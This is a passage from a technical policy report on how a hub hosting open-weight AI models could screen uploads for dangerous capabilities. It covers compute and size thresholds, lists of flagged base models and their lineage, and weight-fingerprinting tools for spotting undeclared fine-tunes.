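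The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of how much compute the new model used, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislature removed that provision in amendments signed in March 2026. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

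President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Rule | Threshold | Use to a hub |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP, with output in language, images or video | Marks the models worth a cheap automated test |
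| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP in total | Marks original models for full review |
| EU, modified model | More than a third of the original's compute | None for triage, since almost every fine-tune falls below it |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations in total | Very little, since few open models reach it |
| Revenue test in both states | $500 million a year | None, since a hobbyist's upload can be as dangerous as a company's |

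A hub can also borrow some of the EU's rules for counting training compute. For a merged model, the Commission adds up the compute used to train all the combined models, so an uploader cannot reset the count to zero by averaging two large models. For a distilled model, it does not require developers to include the compute used to train the parent model. This exclusion may make sense for deciding who has legal duties, but a hub that copied it would treat a small model distilled from a very capable one as an ordinary small model.

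The EU AI Act requires providers to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, so a company that uploads one should already have a compute estimate that the hub can ask for. Smaller open models are mostly exempt from the Act's duty to keep technical documentation, so their uploaders may have no estimate to give.

### Turning compute thresholds into model sizes

Since most uploaders don't state their compute, the hub has to convert any compute threshold into a parameter count, which requires assuming a number of training tokens. Six of the Commission's examples include token counts, which range from about 3.3 trillion to 36 trillion. The table shows how many active parameters a model would need to reach each threshold.

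| Threshold | 3.3 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 5.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.46 billion |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 505 billion | 111 billion | 46 billion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 463 billion |

The bottom row shows why the American threshold is of little use to a hub. The largest model in Hugging Face's summer review, Inkling from Thinking Machines, has 952 billion parameters and activates only some of them for each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take fewer than 10²⁶ operations even if every parameter were active.

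The lower EU threshold in the top row has the opposite problem, because it flags too many models for expert review. Hugging Face's spring report puts the median size of downloaded models at 406 million parameters in 2025 (the mean was 20.8 billion, because a few very large models pull it up). If the hub cautiously assumes 36 trillion training tokens, a language model only slightly larger than the median reaches the threshold of 10²³ FLOP. That is suitable for choosing which models get a test costing a few dollars, but far too low for choosing which need expert review.

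### How well size predicts danger

Dombrowski and colleagues' results for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 suggest that size is a fairly good guide to capability within one generation of models. Very large models also lead on hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the most capable open model the institute had tested was GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Any sensible size threshold would have sent it to review.

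Comparisons between generations are less reassuring. UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. The lag for open models released from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data that put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

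This lag gives a hub some warning. When a closed model first passes a test for a dangerous capability, the hub can expect an open model to do the same within roughly half a year, and can use the time to prepare a test and reconsider its thresholds. UK AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. A preliminary assessment that July by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that one new Chinese model, Kimi K3, was still significantly behind the latest closed models on hacking.

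The lag applies to the best open models, which are nearly all huge. A size trigger misses a small model that acquires the same ability, and small models can improve quickly on a particular task. In Hugging Face's summer review, a model with only 0.85 billion parameters ranked first on a document-reading test, ahead of systems that combined several specialised programs. According to the spring report, fine-tuning for a specific task often narrows the gap between small models and the frontier. Dangerous abilities can be as specialised as reading documents, and some biological models are small from the start.

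Distillation can produce large gains from very little compute. The summer review includes Qwythos-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that its developer trained further on 500 million tokens of output from Anthropic's Claude models. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose 34 percentage points above its base model's. By the formula, the extra training used about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 15 hours on one H100 chip at the Commission's assumed speed. The EU's limit for modifying a model of unknown compute is about 1,200 times higher. MMLU scores are weak evidence about weapons capability, and such a large gain from so little text probably came mostly from teaching the model to use knowledge it already had. But a hub should be just as concerned about hidden knowledge becoming usable as about new knowledge.

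The amount of training data also weakens the link between size and capability. The Commission's examples include a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and another with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. The smaller model used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and the larger one 7.5 × 10²², so a compute threshold of 10²³ FLOP would flag the smaller model but not the larger one. A threshold of one billion parameters would do the reverse.

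The content of the data matters even more than its quantity. The guidelines describe several hypothetical models, including one that transcribes speech, one that plays chess and one that models the weather, that are not general-purpose even though each used 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Similarly, if two developers each trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, but one first removed every paper on dangerous pathogens from its data, the models would have the same parameter count and training compute. A reviewer could tell them apart only by testing them or by getting reliable information about the data.

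### The case for a size threshold

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability but defends it on practical grounds. It argues that nobody can precisely list all the abilities that make a model general-purpose, whereas developers can estimate compute fairly easily, and that a single number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. A threshold also leaves a hub with few original models to review. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 possibly above it. Giving all 327 the $5,000 set of hacking tasks described earlier would cost about $1.6 million, less than half of the example hub's annual budget. Many more models will have passed the threshold since, but a hub could restrict the expensive tests to the larger ones.

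A size threshold works only for original models. If the hub counts compute cumulatively, as the American laws do, every fine-tune of a model above the threshold is also above it. Many of the Qwen derivatives uploaded every day come from bases that used more than 10²³ FLOP, so cumulative counting would send a large share of them to review without showing which ones had changed in a dangerous way. Counting only new compute would let almost all of them through. A hub should use size for original models and lineage for derivatives.

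Critics of compute thresholds mostly object that they go out of date. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the EU's 10²⁵ figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had planned to review the threshold that year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but had not committed to updating it.

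A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed it, which lengthens the queue. As training gets more efficient, developers can reach the same dangerous ability with less compute, so a growing number of dangerous models stay below it. Updating the threshold is hard because raising it would shorten the queue but miss more of the dangerous models, and lowering it would do the opposite. A hub can use its review results to adjust the figure every few months, whereas a legislature has to pick one and leave it in place for years.

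A hub could reasonably set the threshold well below the size of the smallest original model that has failed a capability review. If that model had 30 billion parameters, the hub might review every original language model above 10 billion. This would exclude a lot of harmless activity. Lambert and Brand found that models below 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of downloads of the models they tracked. The hub would also test a random sample of models below the threshold, and lower the threshold whenever one of them failed.

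A hub can safely use a size threshold to add models to the review queue, but a small size should never cancel another trigger. If a 2-billion-parameter model was trained on virus genomes, for example, the hub can infer almost nothing from its size about whether it is dangerous.

### What it takes to evade a size trigger

The tensor shapes in a header are hard to falsify. The software that loads the model uses them to find and arrange the weights, so false shapes will usually make the file fail to load or the model produce nonsense. The format's documentation on Docs.rs also describes a safeguard, a 100-megabyte limit on the header. An uploader could store the weights in an unusual layout and supply a program to rebuild them, but this takes some engineering, and every user would have to trust and run that program. The hub can also easily detect such a program.

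Making a model's size unreadable is much easier than falsifying it. In minutes, an uploader can publish the weights in a format or archive that the hub can't parse, or publish an adapter without naming its base, though either makes the model less convenient for others to use. The hub's best response is to treat an unknown size as large until the uploader provides a readable file. It can still exempt very small files. Even at Bonsai's 1.125 bits per parameter, 10 billion parameters take up 1.4 gigabytes, so a complete model in a much smaller file is almost certainly below a 10-billion threshold.

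A developer can also avoid review by making a model that really is smaller. If the threshold is published, they can plan a new model just under it and lose very little ability. Shrinking a finished model by a large factor usually takes more compute or loses more performance, but the Qwythos example suggests that distilling useful behaviour into an existing small model can take few resources. Checking the header will not reveal any of this, because the parameter count is correct. Keeping the exact threshold private would make it harder to stay just below it, and randomly testing smaller models would catch some of the models that still do.

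Uploaders can easily evade a rule based on declared compute by omitting the figure or understating it, and the finished weights don't show how many tokens the developer used in training. Even honest figures are imprecise, since the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. For instance, a developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

The hub can use the parameter count to roughly check the declared training compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP on one trillion tokens and 1.7 × 10²⁴ on 36 trillion. A declared value of 10²⁰ would imply only about 2 billion tokens, which is far too few to train a competent language model from scratch. Either the figure is false or it covers only the fine-tuning of an existing model, and in both cases the hub should look for a base model. The hub can't confirm a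 declared value that falls within the plausible range, so it should calculate its own estimate using a high token count and use the uploader's figure only if it is higher.

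## Using declared lineage and a list of flagged models

The simplest triage rule for derivatives uses a list of flagged base models. The hub reads the parent named on each upload's model card and sends the upload to review if that parent is on the list. The check takes almost no effort, and it finds fine-tunes that a size threshold would miss. It works only if the list is right and uploaders name the parent models.

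### Who puts a model on the list

Hubs have no established procedure for adding models to a list of flagged models, so a hub would have to write its own. Its reviewers could add a model after a capability review of the version with its refusals removed. The evidence could also come from a government tester such as UK AISI, or from a developer who discovers after release that a model is more capable than expected. Other people should be able to submit evidence too, but their evidence should lead to a review and not directly to a listing, because otherwise a company could use the list to slow down a competitor.

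Each entry in the list of flagged models should give the area of danger, the tests and scores behind the finding, the date, and a hash of every weight file. The hashes let the hub recognise the same files under another name. An entry should cover one model rather than a whole family, because a dangerous result for a family's largest model is weak evidence about its smallest. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) likewise treats the 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 as separate bases with separate descendants.

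An expert review can take 20 business days, and people will keep making derivatives of the model during that time. The hub could add a provisional flag as soon as a model does badly on automated tests, and let the flag expire unless experts confirm it by a fixed date. Until then, the hub would record the model's descendants and run quick tests on them without holding them for long.

A model should come off the list if the finding turns out to be wrong, for example because the model had seen the test questions in training. Reviewers who had no part in the original decision should hear any appeal. If other open models have merely caught up, the model should stay on the list because the hub judges models against a fixed standard, but the hub could relax the restrictions that follow from the flag.

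### The base-model field

According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, uploaders can name a base model in the machine-readable part of the card. They give one identifier for a fine-tune, adapter or quantized copy, and a list of identifiers for a merge. The hub infers which relationship applies, but uploaders can also set it by hand. The parent then appears on the model's page, and users can search for all models derived from it. This gives honest uploaders a reason to fill in the field, because people looking for versions of a popular model will find theirs. But *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the field is optional and that the hub does not verify it.

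The hub also has to check ancestors beyond the named parent. Laufer and colleagues found that Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations, only 18 of which came directly from IBM's model. A rule that checked only the immediate parent would have missed the other 128. Some chains on Hugging Face run to nearly 40 generations. The hub can avoid tracing the whole chain for each upload by storing a list of flagged ancestors with every model and passing it on to each new child.

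Merged models complicate this because they have several parents. Longpre and colleagues traced models back through only the first listed parent to credit downloads to the original developers. That is reasonable for counting downloads, but a triage rule has to follow every parent, or an uploader could hide a flagged parent by listing it second.

### How much lineage is missing

The best-known measurement comes from *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* by Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), who mapped the hub as a graph linking each parent model to its children. Hugging Face then held more than 1.5 million models, but its records supplied only about 400,000 links. Horwitz and colleagues concluded that over 60% of the atlas was unknown, mainly because uploaders had not named a parent. MobileNet, a small image-recognition model, had more than 70 million downloads a month but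 only five documented fine-tunes.

Some models without a named parent are originals, so the share of derivatives with missing lineage may be lower than 60%, though by an unknown amount.

In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), Horwitz, Asaf Shul and Yedid Hoshen had already examined more than 800,000 models. At least 36% had no model card. The team used a language model to read the other cards and found that about 60% of all models had either no card or one without useful information about their origins. From a manual check of 500 cards, they estimated that fewer than half of the remaining 330,000 models named their direct parent, which is at most about one in five of all the models. Many cards named only the original base model at the root of the tree. Knowing the base is often enough for triage, because the flagged model will usually be that base. It is not enough when the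 flagged model is a fine-tune between the base and the upload, such as one that added knowledge of pathogens to a harmless base.

The hub's metadata often lacked the derivations of popular models too, so Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record them for 2,875 heavily downloaded models.

Many uploaders leave the base_model field blank out of habit. The Hugging Face employee julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, asked bartowski, an uploader known for quantized copies, to fill it in. Bartowski liked the result and promised to include it from then on. A hub can fix many blanks this way, since a few accounts and programs produce a large share of derivatives. Some upload software already adds metadata automatically, and Laufer and colleagues found wording that indicates automatic generation in about 30% of derivatives' cards. Horwitz and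 colleagues are pessimistic about compulsory documentation, comparing it to code documentation, which everyone praises but rarely writes. Their objection is weaker if software fills in the field, though an uploader can still delete the entry.

These studies count blank fields, but a filled field can also be wrong. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Llama3-V, which outsiders showed in June 2024 to be substantially copied from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The copying happened even though no hub was threatening to review descendants of MiniCPM at the time. If naming a certain parent meant a delay, false entries would probably become more common, so all of these measurements are likely to overstate how well the field would work as a trigger.

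### What each kind of derivative inherits

A hub has to work out the status of a flagged model's descendants itself, because the evidence on licences suggests that uploaders would not copy the warning from the flagged model's card to their own. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the child had a different licence in 15% of them, often a more permissive one. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that only 27.6% of models trained on datasets with proper copyright notices had kept the notice.

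| Upload | If a parent is on the list | If the hub has cleared every parent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Flagged without new review | Cleared without new review |
| Quantized copy | Flagged without new review | Cleared without new review |
| Adapter | Restricted like its base, with a short review of the pair | No review unless another trigger applies |
| Fine-tune | Short review of what changed | No review unless another trigger applies |
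| Merge | Short review of what the combination can do | No review unless another trigger applies |

If nobody has reviewed the parent, there is no verdict to inherit and the other triggers decide.

**Exact copies.** Identical weights have identical abilities, and the hub can confirm a copy by comparing hashes even if the uploader names no parent. Horwitz and colleagues found that users often download a popular base model and upload it again unchanged. The rule can fail when the repository contains other files. An uploader could put a cleared model in the same folder as an adapter trained on virology papers, so the verdict should apply only to the matching weight files.

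**Quantized copies.** A quantized copy can usually inherit its parent's verdict, because lower precision usually reduces a model's ability only slightly. This saves a great deal of work because copies are so common. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 12,360 repositories associated with the removal of safeguards, of which only 3,471 were original uncensored models. In the atlas, 99.41% of quantized models had no children, so the verdict rarely has to be passed on again. However, uploaders can set the relationship by hand, so a model labeled "quantized" might have been fine-tuned first. The hub should therefore pass on a clearance only after comparing the copy's weights with the parent's. It can pass on a flag without that check, and an uploader who thinks that extreme compression has destroyed the dangerous ability can ask for a test.

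**Adapters.** The reviewer has to load an adapter together with its base model. If the hub already restricts the base, an adapter for it is less urgent than a full fine-tune, because downloading the adapter does not give anyone the base. But an adapter often fits several models with the same tensor shapes, so an uploader could declare a harmless base while users attach the adapter to a flagged fine-tune of it. The reviewer should also test the adapter with flagged relatives of the base that have matching shapes.

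A fine-tune starts with its base's capabilities, so the reviewer can begin from the base's results and repeat the tests that led to the flag. This short review takes far less time than a full one. A score lower than the base's is not enough to clear the fine-tune, since further training may bring the ability back. The main weakness of a short review is that it depends on knowing what changed. Suppose the hub flagged a base for its hacking skills, and an uploader fine-tunes it on laboratory protocols but describes the result only as a customer-service assistant. Repeating only the hacking tests would miss the new danger, so a short review should include a quick test in every area that concerns the hub.

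Some fine-tunes do a different job from their parents. Laufer and colleagues found that the declared task changed in 23% of parent-child pairs. If someone turns a flagged language model into a spam filter that outputs only "spam" or "not spam", the result can no longer explain anything to a user. But the inner layers may still hold most of the original knowledge, and a skilled person could attach a new output layer.

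A merge may keep a flagged parent's ability or dilute it until it disappears. The parents' names don't show which happened, so the quickest way to find out is a short test of the merged model. A list of flagged parents can't catch a merge of two cleared models that crosses a threshold neither parent reached. This can happen when the parents have complementary strengths, such as knowledge of pathogens in one and long-term planning in the other. The hub has to rely on its other triggers to catch these merges.

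### The cost of a single flag

Flagging every Qwen model would send 180 to 210 new derivatives to review each day, about 8% of the hub's 2,400 daily uploads. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found 1,145,805 public models created in 2025, or about 3,100 a day, which would lower the share to about 6%.

Flagging all of Qwen would add about 195 uploads a day to the example hub's queue of 122. Running a $50 agent benchmark once on each of the 195 would cost $9,750, almost the whole daily budget of $10,000.

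The inheritance rules reduce this a little. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's August report, counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the GGUF format, about 19% of Qwen's 151,448 derivatives. If new uploads follow the same pattern, about 37 of the 195 would inherit their parent's verdict, and testing the other 158 would cost $7,900 a day. The saving is probably larger, because repositories in this format grew by 464% in seven months and other quantized formats would add to the total.

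A flag on one model is usually much cheaper. Alibaba has released more than 460 open Qwen models, according to Fortune (2026), which works out at an average of about 330 derivatives each. But some families are much larger. The group of connected models around Mistral-7B, a language model from the French company Mistral, had about 17,500 members when Horwitz and colleagues studied it. The next table shows what it would cost to run one $50 test on every public derivative, and how long it would take if the hub spent its whole budget on this. The figures for Google come from the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes, and those for Meta and Llama are calculated from the ratios in that report.

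| Flagged | Public derivatives | One $50 run on each | Time at 200 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Qwen models | 151,448 | $7.6 million | About 760 days |
| All Google models | 82,506 | $4.1 million | About 410 days |
| All Meta models | About 58,000 | $2.9 million | About 290 days |
| Llama models only | About 32,000 | $1.6 million | About 160 days |
| Mistral-7B and its relatives | About 17,500 | $875,000 | About 90 days |

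Flagging a base model can also delay other companies' releases. The AI Wire reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese models, so a flag on one Chinese base could delay several large American launches. These delays are a good reason to require strong evidence for a permanent flag, but they don't justify leaving a dangerous model off the list. A popular base has more descendants to review because more people are spreading its abilities by building on it.

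### Flagging a base that already has descendants

A hub will often discover late that a base model is dangerous, perhaps because a better test has appeared. By then the model may have thousands of public descendants, and the hub has to decide which to deal with first.

The hub can begin by restricting the flagged base model and its exact and quantized copies, which need no new review. It should restrict them all on the same day, because otherwise users can switch from the base to a copy. It should search by file hash as well as by declared parent, to catch exact copies with no declared parent.

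The remaining descendants need short reviews, and the hub can use download counts to order them. If downloads of Qwen's derivatives are as concentrated as downloads across the whole hub, about 2,300 derivatives account for nearly all of those downloads, and the hub could give each a $50 test in under two weeks. It should also move rarely downloaded models up the queue if their model cards or datasets mention biology or hacking.

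A model's own downloads can understate its importance. Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models with children, the descendants had more downloads in total than the model itself. They propose adding the two figures. A hub that ordered its queue by this sum would review the influential fine-tunes early, and each review would settle the status of many copies descended from them.

Deciding what should happen to descendants while they wait for review is harder. Restricting the base achieves little if the hub leaves them all public, because many fine-tunes will have kept the dangerous ability, but withdrawing them all punishes thousands of people for a discovery about somebody else's model. For a base with a few thousand descendants, the hub could limit all of them to identified users for several weeks and lift the limit on each one when it passes. Doing the same for every Qwen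 derivative would restrict about one in twenty of the hub's public models for up to two years, which seems excessive. For a family that large, it would be better to restrict the copies, the most downloaded fine-tunes and anything with a worrying description, and leave the rest public with a notice until the hub reviews them.

The hub must also keep its record of a flagged model after the model has disappeared. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of 33,870 source models (models with no parent) had disappeared from Hugging Face. One was the original repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, which left 3,038 references to it broken. The model was still easy to get. When Longpre and colleagues ranked models created between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads, two repositories bearing its name came second and fifth, presumably as re-uploads. If the hub had flagged the original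 and then deleted its record along with the repository, it would have lost the link between the model and thousands of its descendants.

### What it takes to evade the rule

Uploaders can leave the base-model field blank without penalty, and a blank attracts no attention because so many harmless uploads have one. A hub can't review every upload with a blank field, but it could require each uploader to either name a parent model or state that the model is an original. Uploaders could still lie, but this rule would separate forgetful uploaders from dishonest ones and give the hub clear grounds for removing a model after a false statement.

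An uploader can falsely declare a harmless parent with one line of text. The header is enough to detect this if the declared parent has a different architecture. But a harmless relative of the flagged model will often have exactly the same tensor shapes, and then only a comparison of the weights can show that the entry is false. Bin Adil and Aamir's software makes this comparison and reports a conflict when the weights are strongly inconsistent with the declared parent. It doesn't treat a blank field as a conflict, which is fair to careless uploaders but makes leaving the field blank the better option for anyone hiding a flagged parent. The hub therefore has to compare uploads that name no parent with the flagged models.

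## Detecting undeclared fine-tunes from the weights

An undeclared fine-tune still contains most of its parent's weights, slightly altered, so a hub can find fine-tunes of flagged models by comparing each upload's weights with those of the flagged models.

### Why ancestry shows in the weights

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's trained weights and usually changes them very little. A researcher can measure the change by writing out each model's weights as one long vector and computing the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the models are unrelated. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine of 0.9986 between Meta's Llama-2-7B and Vicuna, a chat model that other developers fine-tuned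 from it. If fine-tuning changed the weights in a random direction, the change was about 5% as large as the weights themselves.

Separately trained models usually score close to zero, even if they share an architecture. Two random lists of n numbers typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is roughly 0.00001 for seven billion numbers. Training on similar text doesn't make the models' weights similar, because an enormous number of different weight arrangements can produce the same ability, and which one a model reaches depends on its random starting values.

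In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) trained four models of 291 million parameters, using two sets of random starting values and two datasets. Models trained on different data still matched if they had the same starting values, but sharing only the training data didn't produce a match.

Weight comparison detects a shared starting point, not shared knowledge, so it can't detect distillation into a new model. It can also match two models when neither descends from the other. For example, a developer might start two models from the same random values but leave all pathogen research out of one model's training data. The weights would probably match, even though only one of the models had learned the dangerous material.

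### From file hashes to singular values

The test that takes the least compute is comparing the hashes of two model files, but it finds only exact copies. Hashing each tensor separately still works if somebody splits the file differently, and it can catch a fine-tune whose developer left some layers unchanged.

Cosine similarity comes next. If a and b are the two lists of weights, the formula is:

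cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

HuRef, published by Zeng and colleagues in 2024, uses this comparison. It works well after ordinary fine-tuning, quantization and many merges. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it gave a score of 0.91 for a version of Llama-2-7B that had lost half its weights and then received some retraining. Llemma, a mathematics model with much more additional training, scored 0.51, still far above zero. But the two lists must have the same length and order. The two Sheared-Llama models, which were cut down from Llama-2-7B to 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, both scored zero, as unrelated models do.

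A method that doesn't depend on the exact position of each weight can survive larger changes. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, look at the attention matrices, which control how a model combines information from different words. Each layer has four of them, called query, key, value and output. For each kind of matrix, the method measures how spread out the numbers are at every layer, which gives a curve from the bottom of the model to the top:

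σₗ = standard deviation of all the numbers in the matrix at layer l

zₗ = (σₗ − average of σ over all layers) ÷ (standard deviation of σ over all layers)

The score is the correlation between the two models' z curves, averaged over the four kinds of matrix. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the score. If the models have different numbers of layers, the method stretches the shorter curve to match the longer one. Yoon and colleagues found very similar curves for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Nvidia's fine-tune of it. The curves also stayed similar after Alibaba turned a small Qwen model into a mixture-of-experts model. However, the method reduces a 32-layer model to 128 numbers, which discards almost all the information in the weights, and unrelated models often have somewhat similar curves.

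Singular values keep more of that information. Multiplying by a matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values are the amounts of stretch. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning mainly affects the directions with small singular values, while the large ones stay stable. Their method, GhostSpec, calculates two products for each layer:

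M₁ = W_query × W_keyᵀ  and  M₂ = W_value × W_output

It finds the singular values of each product, keeps the r largest and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. If s and t are the resulting lists for a layer of each model, the distance between the layers is:

d = (1/r) × [(s₁ − t₁)² + … + (sᵣ − tᵣ)²]

GhostSpec averages d over the two products, finds the best alignment between the models' layers, and converts the average distance into a similarity score. The two Sheared-Llama models, which scored zero on cosine, scored 0.89 and 0.90. The products stay the same under some rearrangements that an uploader could use to disguise a model. But OPT-6.7B, an unrelated model, scored 0.50, so a middling score is weak evidence that two models are related.

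| Comparison | Ordinary changes it survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Renaming | Any change to a weight |
| Cosine similarity | Fine-tuning, quantization, many merges | Changed shapes, very heavy retraining |
| Standard-deviation curves | Long further training, conversion to mixture-of-experts | High scores between some unrelated models |
| Singular values | Fine-tuning, pruning, added or removed layers | More computation, some middling scores for unrelated models |

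Zhang and Goldstein compared several methods on LeaFBench, a set of language models with known ancestry. With thresholds that allowed false matches in 1% of unrelated pairs, HuRef found 94.3% of the related pairs and the standard-deviation curves found 99.2%. Zhang and Goldstein's own method, MDIR, found them all. But at a 1% false-positive rate, a hub comparing 2,400 uploads a day with just one flagged model could expect up to 24 false matches daily.

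MDIR calculates a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match so well by chance. It starts with the embedding matrices, which hold a list of n numbers for each token. It finds the rotation that best lines up one matrix with the other, then measures how close the rotation is to a simple reordering of the n dimensions. If c is that closeness, with a maximum of n, then:

p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

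The factor n! accounts for the number of possible reorderings. In one test, Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model with n = 896 a new tokenizer and retrained it with new embeddings. After 1.64 billion tokens, c was 94.5 and the match was not significant. After 3.28 billion tokens, c was 179.6 and p was about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. By then the new embeddings had aligned with the rest of the model, which still came from Qwen.

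### How modelDNA checks an upload

modelDNA (Bin Adil and Aamir, July 2026) combines several of these comparisons and runs on an ordinary computer. It makes a compact summary of a model's weights, called a weight fingerprint, and compares it with stored fingerprints of 37 well-known base models.

The tool first reads the file header to find where each tensor is. It gives the tensors standard names so that it can match the query matrix in layer 5 of one model with the same matrix in another. It then samples 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers from each large tensor. It chooses the block positions pseudorandomly, using only a fixed seed and the tensor's standard name, layer and size. Two models of the same shape are therefore sampled at the same positions, and the cosine similarity between the samples is a good estimate of the cosine similarity between the whole tensors.

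Sampling avoids reading most of the file. In a model with seven large tensors in each of 32 layers, the sampled blocks contain about 117 million numbers, or 235 megabytes at 16 bits each. Bin Adil and Aamir give a range of 100 to 300 megabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, whose full file is about 15 gigabytes. The process takes about two minutes over an ordinary internet connection, and the stored fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes.

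The fingerprint supports four comparisons. They are the cosine of the sampled weights, the standard-deviation curves, the largest singular values from every fourth layer, and the small lists of scaling factors and biases that sit between the large tensors. A logistic formula turns the four similarity scores, x₁ to x₄, into a probability of shared ancestry:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄))

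Bin Adil and Aamir chose the b values using artificial families of models. They did not allow b₁ to b₄ to be negative, so greater similarity can never lower the probability. If the tool can't calculate a score, it uses the average score for unrelated models instead.

The tool reports a match only if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports the evidence as suggestive but not conclusive. It also reports a tie if two base models from the same family fit almost equally well, as can happen with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B.

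Quantized copies need an extra step because their weights are stored in a packed format. For GGUF files, modelDNA reads the blocks it needs and converts them back to ordinary numbers. It also undoes a reordering of the attention weights that the usual conversion software introduces. In one test, it read 149 megabytes of a 4.4-gigabyte copy of Mistral-7B. The copy's cosine similarity was 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

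### How far to trust the results

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 real models from six families. They took each model's ancestry from its developer's documentation rather than from the base-model field, which the tool is meant to check. They scored 13 of the models against eight candidate parents, and the tool ranked the right parent first for all 13. It produced no false positives in 107 pairs of unrelated models. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66.

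These results are good, but the samples are small. A true false-positive rate of 2.8% per comparison would still produce no errors in 107 independent comparisons about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out rates up to about that level with 95% confidence. Many of the 107 pairs share a model, so they provide less evidence than independent pairs would. At the same confidence level, finding 13 parents out of 13 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 79%.

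The two unscored models were harder cases. One had added layers, and the other was a copy in an unusual quantized format. modelDNA didn't report a confident match for either, so with them included, it confidently detected ancestry in 13 of 15 cases. The test also left out wrong parents from the same family as the true parent, so the zero false positives don't measure how well modelDNA can tell two closely related bases apart.

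The risk of a false match grows with the number of flagged models. If each comparison has a false-positive rate of f and errors are independent, an unrelated upload compared with k flagged models has a probability of 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ of matching at least one. The next table shows how many false matches this would produce among 2,400 unrelated uploads a day.

| False-positive rate per comparison | 1 flagged model | 10 flagged models | 100 flagged models |
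|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 67 | 593 | 2,260 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 24 | 228 |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 2 | 24 |

The top row is a worst case, because many uploads are image or speech models that the hub can rule out from their headers. But a hub with a long list of flagged models still needs an error rate nearer 0.01% than 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 independent comparisons without an error. Pairing 250 separately trained models would give that many comparisons, but they would not be independent, and there may not be 250 such models of any one shape.

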